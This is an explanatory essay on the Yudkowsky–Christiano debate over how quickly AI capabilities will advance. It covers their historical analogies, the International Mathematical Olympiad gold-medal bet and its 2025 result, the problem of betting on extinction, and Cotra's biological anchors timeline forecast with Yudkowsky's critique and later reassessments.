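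Cotra then found that they differed over how long an AI would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. A weak system could never do it. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time needed to go from never to short as AI improved, while Christiano expected it to go from never to very long and then shrink. Christiano guessed that it might halve each year, and said she had probably identified the main disagreement.

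### Chimpanzees, elephants and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was human evolution. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so humans differ from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees by a modest set of changes, yet only humans reached the Moon. He concluded that a small change in the design of a mind can open up a vast range of abilities. Christiano's essay had already argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that designs that open up such a range of abilities still exist, and that somebody may stumble on one.

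Christiano, talking with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September, guessed that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mainly brain size. Yudkowsky objected that elephants and large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue more easily than our ancestors could, so they should have got there first if size were enough. Cotra pointed out that this shows some innovation between dinosaurs and humans, a much longer stretch than that between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require a major innovation in the last step "the same way". That considerably weakens the precedent for a jump in AI capabilities, because the last step might have been largely a matter of scaling up what was already there. Yudkowsky still expected that evolution had changed a good deal of brain circuitry along the way.

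In November, Yudkowsky tried another version of the argument. Humans were slower than cheetahs until very late in their history, so an investor who wanted faster animals would have put money into muscles and tendons and ignored humans. He suggested that developers might likewise put money into profitable robots while AGI developed unnoticed. Christiano replied that what matters is when AIs can replace the people who design robots, and that evolution has no counterpart to those people. He conceded that evolution's winner-take-all result looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own.

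### Go, aeroplanes and language models

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and Yudkowsky held that people who reason as Christiano does were unprepared for it. Go programs had gained about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year since 1980, so Christiano put DeepMind's later, self-taught version about five years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated with Elo ratings, the points scale used in chess. The old pace was about 200 points a year, and DeepMind placed its system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and for a testing method that exaggerates gaps, his best guess was ten years of progress, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

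Christiano thought the jump in Go was to be expected, because hardly anyone had put money into the game before a large laboratory arrived. Yudkowsky replied that AGI might arrive in a similarly neglected field. He also remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, although the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open stood at 65% on the eve of the match. They disagreed less about chess. Yudkowsky expected a bump in the ratings for IBM's Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs, but had no firm view, and Christiano did not know how much neural networks had added.

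Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly chose different things to measure when they discussed older technologies. Yudkowsky observed that the Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Christiano said that their aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then there was an aeroplane industry. Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in quantities that many people are trying to improve, such as cost per mile travelled, but not necessarily in others, such as the height a machine can fly. Bensinger doubted that any of this was relevant to AI, because the power of the first working AGI depends on facts about algorithms, and we can learn little about those from bridges and steamships.

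Christiano conceded that the atomic bomb was a more extreme case than almost anything else. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the United States, which ran it, accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about GPT-3 was more useful because it led to a forecast. GPT-3 seemed not to understand what was going on. Christiano expected larger versions to overcome this with routine adjustments and perhaps a new training objective. Yudkowsky expected that to take a major new idea, and thought AGI needed at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four.

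In the follow-up, Christiano and colleagues looked at the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation improved results more than quadrupling the computing power. He then checked the original transformer paper and found a gain equivalent to about 100 times the computing power for translating English into German and about 10 times for English into French. He counted this and AlphaFold as evidence against his view, but predicted that such gains would keep shrinking as the field grew.

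### EfficientZero

On 3 November Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky turned to a new case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky first compared this with 200 million frames for DeepMind's earlier MuZero, but that figure was for a version that replayed past frames. Without replays, MuZero needed 20 billion. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Shah glanced at the paper and saw no huge leap. It reported scores 170% (mean) and 180% (median) better than the previous best, which he had taken to mean 1.7 and 1.8 times the old scores rather than 2.7 and 2.8 times.

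Yudkowsky pointed out that neither ratio measures efficiency, which depends on how many frames the older program would need to catch up. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, estimated about four times as many for the version with replays. Christiano said that progress on this test had been roughly fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was unremarkable. He also suspected that DeepMind had not been trying hard at it, and a friend of Barnes's at the company gave an account consistent with this. DeepMind had meanwhile published a similar result.

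Karnofsky asked why the conversation had not paused at "four times". Yudkowsky replied that he had first thought the gain was between ten and a hundred times, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and did not count against Christiano's view. On 26 November he wrote "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano deserved some credit for giving the outcome a higher probability. This was the clearest result of the exchange, but a small one, because few people were competing to build AI that learns Atari games quickly and Christiano's theory makes confident predictions only about crowded fields.

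### Why the past did not settle it

Nearly every case was consistent with both views. If progress jumped, Christiano could usually show that few people had been working on the problem. If it was smooth, Yudkowsky could say that he had predicted a sudden *last* step and did not dispute the ordinary trends before it. He too would expect a trend with two years of data behind it to continue.

Christiano was exasperated that Yudkowsky kept saying people like him were surprised by reality, so he offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, from benchmark scores to wages. Yudkowsky replied that they would both consult the same trend lines and arrive at the same number. He wanted Christiano to make bolder predictions than an ordinary forecaster would, since Christiano's view implied a more orderly world. They later agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

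Yudkowsky and Christiano had more success when they asked what would make each of them worry that the other was right. Yudkowsky said that spending above $50 billion on a single AGI project would start to look a little like the future Christiano expected, and that spending $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times likelier if Christiano was right. Christiano said he would worry if AI seemed very capable but added little economic value, or if small teams matched a crowded field's best results with a tenth of the computing power. He gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann Hypothesis before AI drove world growth to a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events likelier than Christiano did, mainly because he doubted the growth would come before the world ended.

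### The record to late 2026

Broad measures of AI ability have risen quickly and fairly smoothly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Estimated task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

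Progress on individual tests can look far more abrupt. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation scored the best model below 1% at the launch in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. In 2021 Yudkowsky had predicted that the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its passing the best humans would keep shrinking. Christiano had expected such crossings to take years rather than decades, so a rise this large in six months slightly favors Yudkowsky's view. The evidence is weak because the scoring can exaggerate a jump. Models earn very little for completing a level in many more actions than people take. A model can therefore finish levels and still score close to zero, and its score can climb steeply once it needs fewer actions.

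AI spending favours Christiano's view. *Tom's Hardware* reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77%. That money pays for data centres that serve many models, so it does not strictly meet Yudkowsky's $50 billion sign. But Yudkowsky had called Christiano's scenario, in which trillions of dollars flow into AI before the end, "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and spending has since moved a long way towards it.

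Christiano did worse on chips. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that Nvidia's lead would not last and that rivals would erode its markup. *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion. Revenue does not measure a lead directly, but Nvidia's continued growth at this pace in a crowded and extremely lucrative market counts somewhat against Christiano's theory, which relies on competitors to close gaps.

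Coding assistants improved step by step and became very useful before any catastrophe, as Christiano had forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

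Christiano's crossover, however, depends on how much faster research moves overall, after accounting for every bottleneck, rather than on the share of the work that AIs do. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

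The September 2026 papers on this feedback loop disagree about how strong it is. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. *Help Net Security* reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. According to the magazine *Exame*, a paper by more than 20 researchers offered tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

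A feedback loop alone does not distinguish the two views, because both men expected one. Neither does a straight line on a benchmark graph or an AI that writes most of a company's code. The shorter doubling times are also ambiguous, because spending rose steeply over the same years. Yudkowsky's view would gain strong support if a small group beat a crowded field by a factor of ten in computing power, or if AIs went from helping with research to far outperforming people within weeks. It would support Christiano's view if the time the field takes to double its progress fell from a year to six months and then to three as AIs took over the work. The four-year doubling of world output would also support him, but the economy is growing far too slowly for that at present.

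## What did the two sides bet on, and who won?

Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, which led to one public wager on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AIs from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won, though 16% is not a confident forecast.

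### Why most proposals failed

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to frame a bet on the income of Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky thought it might stagnate for five years or leap within two, and said he might be talked into backing "literally anything else but that". He suggested that Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential, and that he would win if the curve was jumpier. Both then found flaws in this test. Christiano worried that programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, which would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky added that competing sellers might earn far less than their tools were worth to users. They moved on without agreeing terms.

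Later that month Cotra proposed choosing a basket of benchmarks and counting how many scores rose faster over two or three years than the trend for larger models implied. Yudkowsky expected disagreement over what counts as breaking a trend.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a clean test when they discussed machine translation. Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, by a factor of ten in computing power the following year. Yudkowsky then asked what Christiano would want to know about a hypothetical case in which DeepMind released a translator in 2023 that was about as good as a person, with a graph showing that it had passed the previous best method using a twelfth of the training computation. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translator was by then, and whether the product served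 a market large enough to justify its research costs. Both doubted they would see such a graph, because nobody had much reason to publish one for an expensive model.

They also considered betting on whether a machine would prove the Riemann Hypothesis before world growth reached 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance that a machine would prove it before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was a long way off and 40% if AGI was about five years away. He hesitated to bet at high odds because growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI.

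These difficulties came from Yudkowsky's belief that the end point is easier to predict than the path. He told Christiano that his more confident statements concerned what happens after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". One of his defenders later argued similarly that people could have used physics to predict that they would one day send a probe to the Moon, long before anyone could say when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. On this view, Yudkowsky has no special knowledge of next year's benchmarks. He would rather bet against a whole collection of Christiano's forecasts.

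Christiano was willing to accept that he and Yudkowsky disagreed only about AGI and agreed about everything before it, but he said Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that his worldview had made great predictions and its rivals bad ones. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, was harsher. He argued that Yudkowsky's view yields either no near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones or only predictions that are hard to bet on. Turner wrote that he had tried to put a bet with Soares into precise terms, but the attempt went nowhere.

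The Moon comparison shows that someone can know a destination without knowing the route. But people had good reason to trust the physics because it had passed many tests on Earth before anyone applied it to the Moon, and Christiano was asking for tests of that kind.

### The terms of the olympiad bet

Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The bet grew out of a comment thread in November 2021, where someone quoted a forecast by users of the prediction site Metaculus. They gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to AI developers. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16%, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

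Christiano, who had been at the olympiad in 2008, started at 4%. He went through the ten most recent papers and imagined how a very impressive automated theorem prover would do on each. Two looked possible, four looked tough but possible, and four looked out of reach. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, and he raised his figure to 8%.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms that February. For Yudkowsky to win, an AI built before the olympiad had to win gold under contest time limits in one of the years 2022 to 2025. The two men ignored the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release the AI publicly beforehand. They bet reputation, and Christiano promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win. One bit is a factor of two, the ratio of 16% to 8%.

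Christiano added a separate forecast, of 4%, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The hardest problem was normally problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). He cared more about this forecast because a machine could win gold in a lucky year by grinding through routine problems. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for it.

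### What happened at the olympiads

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, they took up to three days on some problems, so they broke the time limit. Christiano had in any case put the chance of bronze or silver at about 20% and said that neither would earn Yudkowsky any credit. Problem 6, which the systems solved, was algebra that year, so the clause on the hardest problem may have pointed to problem 3, but the time limit rules out the whole attempt either way.

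At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the gold threshold. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI did not take part in the official assessment and had three former medallists grade its proofs.

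The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into results whose test conditions nobody had disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that a human team would also do far better if its leader could submit only the best of six students' answers, or quietly withdraw when all six did badly. Christiano had already addressed some of these concerns in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market. He said he would let a company grade its own proofs if the grading looked defensible, and let an AI generate many candidate proofs if it chose one by itself. He would not accept a company making a hundred full attempts and reporting the one that won gold. OpenAI's account leaves some of these details open, but Google's officially graded result is enough to settle the gold-medal clause in Yudkowsky's favour.

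Christiano was right about the hardest problem. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could handle hard, unusual combinatorics, and neither AI solved problem 6, which was combinatorics in 2025. He was less right about how an AI would win gold. He had pictured a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with a low medal threshold, but general language models won in a year when gold required solving five problems. The exam did help them, since more than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3, a larger share than in any of the previous ten years.

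Just before the contest, traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold at 45%. The market's rules let either man settle it, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that it resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Christiano had partially conceded before the contest, writing that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent with his early, more extreme statements had lowered his final figure. The bet did not cover the 2026 olympiad.

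### How much the result should change anyone's mind

Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories of AI progress are equally likely, and that the theories imply 16% and 8% chances of an AI winning gold. A gold medal is then twice as likely under Yudkowsky's theory, so the reader multiplies the odds by two, from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the probability of his theory from 50% to 67%. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the probability of his theory would have risen only from 50% to 52%. Christiano's correct forecast on the hardest problem is weak evidence for the same reason. Even against a rival who had given AI a 10% chance of solving it, the odds would shift in his favour by a factor of only about 1.07.

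The assumption that the theories imply these numbers is weak. Yudkowsky reached 16% by doubling a figure from Metaculus, and Christiano reached 8% by looking at old exam papers. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it, so his theory of smooth progress in crowded fields barely applied to it. He first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more accurate, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

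As a middle case, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the numbers reflect the theories, and that otherwise both theories imply 12%. The probability of a gold is then 13% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11% under Christiano's, a ratio of about 1.18.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's theory before the result | After, if the ratio is 2 | After, if it is 1.18 | After, if it is 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
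| 10% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 67% | 54% | 51% |

Christiano also said in advance how a gold would change his own views, which few people in these debates have done. He would raise his chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. If the AI won in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, he would shift less in the same direction. These are large shifts, given that he thought the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends on when people decide to make a serious effort, rather than on gradual scaling.

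OpenAI's account of its success doesn't clearly support that reason. The company credited general-purpose training and letting the model think for hours, which sounds like scaling. But it also credited a small team led by Alexander Wei, who had pursued an idea few colleagues believed in, and that sounds more like Yudkowsky's picture of progress. The shift towards earlier dates seems easier to justify, since the result surprised forecasters generally. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes median forecasts for an AI gold medal that fell from 2043 in July 2021 to 2026 by July 2024.

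### Betting on extinction

Mikhail Samin bet in 2023 that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2027, and won. After the result, he said he was also more than 70% confident that AI would kill everyone. A bet on that prediction could not pay out if he were right, because nobody would be left to pay him or learn from the result.

The usual solution to the payment problem is for the moderate to pay first. Suppose a moderate gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if people are still alive. At 4% interest, the $100 would have grown to $148 anyway. A moderate who thinks extinction within the decade has a 10% chance needs a repayment of at least $164 to break even. A pessimist who thinks the chance is 50% should be willing to promise up to $296. They can therefore agree on a deal, but it is a loan at a high interest rate. The repayment they agree on depends on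 how much the pessimist wants cash now and how far the moderate trusts them to repay, as well as on their beliefs about AI.

The alternative is to bet on a sign that would appear before the end. Yudkowsky had said that spending $10 trillion on one model and programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year would be signs that Christiano was right. Christiano replied that he never expected many programmers to earn that much, and that he didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

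Christiano offered a different sign, giving a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the world seemed likely to end before four such years could pass, for example if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano admitted that the conditions were somewhat arbitrary. Like his doubling test, this bet could hardly pay Yudkowsky before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

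Even a settled bet on survival would do little to test the prediction in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because that prediction applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. If people are alive in 2035 and nobody has built one, the prediction will still be untested.

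## Can the brain or evolution tell us when transformative AI will arrive?

Before the olympiad bet, Cotra had estimated when transformative AI would arrive, in her biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky called her method the biggest influence on his own forecast apart from his trust in other people's judgement. Yudkowsky wanted to discard the method entirely.

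Cotra released the report as a draft in September 2020. In her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the main charts on social media, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view.

### From a brain to a date

Researchers measure the training of an AI in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. GPT-3 took about 10^23. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI with methods like those of 2020, and then in what year some project could afford that many. Nobody knew the requirement, so she used several biological quantities, or "anchors", as guesses:

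- The lifetime anchor supposes that an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up.
- The neural-network anchors suppose a network about the size of the brain, trained the way developers train networks now, on far more examples than any person sees. There are three versions, for AIs that must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.
- The genome anchor supposes that the network needs only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as there are bytes in the human genome, but that finding the right values takes a process like evolution, according to CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre.
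- The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal brain in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Nearly all of it happened in nematode worms.

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, and the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors a combined 25%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report.

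The lifetime anchor, the simplest to work through, is based on the computation a human brain performs over 32 years. A common estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second gives a total of about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra put the requirement at about 10^28 with the techniques of 2020, since developers may use computation less efficiently than a brain does. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every three and a half years until it had fallen a hundredfold. Hardware would also get cheaper and companies would spend more. The growth rates in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) imply that together these two trends multiply the largest affordable training run by about 2.8 a year.

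| Year | Affordable training run (FLOP) | Lifetime anchor's requirement (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 10^23 | 10^28 |
| 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

On these round numbers the two columns meet in 2029, so that is this anchor's median year. The other anchors require much more computation. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the model combined all the anchors to give a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median at the time was about 2050.

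### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky wrote his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), as an invented dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters from 1988 to 2020. He thought the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph only the first. The computing power needed keeps falling as AI developers learn more, and forecasters can't work out how much is needed in any given year from the biology of the brain.

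Yudkowsky's main argument was that brains and computers use resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know how either turns it into thought.

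Yudkowsky also thought such forecasts had a bad record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec studied the retina, estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. The hardware arrived in 2008, close to his forecast, but strong AI did not. Ray Kurzweil later estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 operations a second. Around 2006 someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky included his own failed forecast, written at nineteen, that the most realistic date for an AI able to improve itself past human level was 2020.

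Each forecaster thought he had corrected the previous one's mistake by picking a better biological quantity, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had done the same. He was also suspicious of her median, 2050, because it was exactly thirty years from 2020. According to a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. When the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy mentions that the model also assumes better algorithms halve computing costs every two to three years, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it land so exactly on thirty years.

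He then tested that assumption on the past. If algorithms had improved at this rate since 2006, they would have been about 50 times as efficient by 2021, so anyone with 50 times the computing power should have been able to match any AI of 2021 using the techniques of 2006. He thought that was plainly false, because in 2006 nobody knew how to use so much computation. Networks more than a few layers deep didn't train properly. The team that won a film-recommendation contest in 2007 had averaged 107 separate models, since nobody had a standard way to turn more computing power into one better model.

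Yudkowsky has a character called Humbali defend Cotra's forecast badly. Humbali argues that since Yudkowsky might be wrong, Yudkowsky should move his estimate towards 2050, the more uncertain view. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away would be even more spread out, yet it would imply near certainty that AGI won't come within a thousand years. So admitting doubt doesn't by itself justify a later forecast. Yudkowsky says that nobody at Open Philanthropy argued like Humbali.

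An Open Philanthropy character invented by Yudkowsky points out that he has called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, and that the two claims conflict. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and separates them. He argues that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he believes for other reasons that 2050 is too late. He declines to give a year, but acknowledges that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050.

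### The method as an upper bound

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra didn't make. She had estimated when one brute-force route would become affordable. If somebody found a cheaper route first, transformative AI would come sooner, so her date was a "soft upper bound". In an earlier essay, Karnofsky had acknowledged most of the weaknesses that critics pointed out, but still found the method useful for bounding timelines.

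Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument in the dialogue. An upper bound holds only if the brute-force route works, and he doubted it would. He suspected that a scaled-up copy of the exact GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. In their clearest disagreement about AI itself, Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, given enough computation and decades of further work, would probably succeed. He called this claim "tentative and probably true", while Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false.

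Karnofsky's defence doesn't quite match the way Cotra used her numbers. She wrote that her probabilities were in one sense underestimates, since they covered only one route to transformative AI. But she also thought several other distortions made them too high, and for the time being she treated the result as "a rough central estimate". Readers were therefore right to take 2050 as her best guess.

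Karnofsky's reply about Platt's rule was stronger. His own median after reading the report was about 2060, forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and expected transformative AI within fifteen years. He also thought that Moravec's forecast looked good in hindsight. If transformative AI arrives around 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much better than the common opinion of the time, which was that it was nowhere near. Karnofsky conceded that the report gave people who had shorter timelines on other grounds no reason to change their minds. His case against short timelines was mostly that the burden of proof lay on the people who held them.

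Shulman defended the emphasis on computation in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue. Progress in AI depends on computing power, researchers' labour and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. On plausible estimates hardware had contributed more, so he thought it deserved the most attention in a forecast. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether the chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 with enough hardware. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm makes good use of computation only up to some limit, and that new algorithms mainly raise the limit.

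Debaters used chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. One commenter reported that modern software could have won it for about a fiftieth of what Fritz's computing cost, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware matters more by that measure, but software matters more if the goal is to play at the standard of 2015, which programs from 1995 can't reach on any practical amount of hardware. The apparent speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether one measures it on an old, easy task or a new, hard one. This dependence later turned out to be the weak point of Cotra's forecast.

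### What went wrong with the date

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. According to a published abstract, she did so because she now set a lower bar for what counts as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The change brought her closer to Yudkowsky's dates, but none of these reasons was his argument that the method was worthless.

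Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 and concluded that most of its structure had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, and Cotra had come close on both spending and hardware prices. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's data showed 200%, a tripling. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at 30% a year and about 59,000-fold at 200%. John Crox, who worked through the comparison in 2025, put the correct growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson and got AGI in 2030, compared with 2043 using Davidson's own numbers.

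Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has yet performed. This caution explains only part of the error, since halving every 16 months means improving by about 70% a year, far from 200%. The rest came from the choice of task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and gains are larger at the frontier.

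Other critics came near this point before Alexander. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two trends, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and said the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers rather than uncertain ones. Yudkowsky had made his joke about tunable parameters in reply to Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and had warned that even a modest change of technique would upset the forecast if it more than halved costs every two years.

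So Yudkowsky was right that the date was untrustworthy and too late, but his explanation has held up less well. He expected AI to leave the current approach behind, and Alexander sees no such break so far. The closest thing to one is the practice, since 2024, of letting models compute for longer before they answer. Models also kept improving well past GPT-4, but developers changed the training as well as the scale, so this doesn't strictly test his claim about the exact GPT design. Yudkowsky also doubted that mixture-of-experts, which splits a network into parts that handle different inputs, would lead anywhere, but DeepSeek and others now build large models that way. He had added that if he was wrong about it, the technique would illustrate his larger point that developers find more efficient methods, and it does.

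Alexander accepts a looser form of Yudkowsky's reasoning, that either the current approach would succeed early or people would replace it before 2050. Yudkowsky has since written that his critique is clearly correct in retrospect and had roughly zero effect on Open Philanthropy. The record doesn't fully support this, because if the method were worthless, correcting a single rate should not have brought its answer so close to what forecasters now expect. But agreement with current forecasts is weak evidence, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and the forecasters may be wrong too.

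### Forecasts in 2026

If the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI, those runs now use more than 10^26 FLOP. With better algorithms, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP using 2020 techniques, roughly ten times the lifetime anchor's requirement. No AI is transformative yet, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low. Training runs are still some way short of the anchors to which Cotra gave most of her weight.

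Forecasts vary by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters define the target differently. In July 2026 the median on Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported medians of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its best forecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. It required AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that its median expert seems to underestimate progress. Many forecasters have therefore moved away from Platt's thirty years, which would now point to 2056, and the experts who remain closest to it were using the most demanding definition.

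Karnofsky's upper bound has not been refuted, but only a long delay could refute it. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises a separate objection, that recreating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, while Cotra's total counts only their brains. If that simulation takes enough computation, even the most conservative anchor is not an upper bound.

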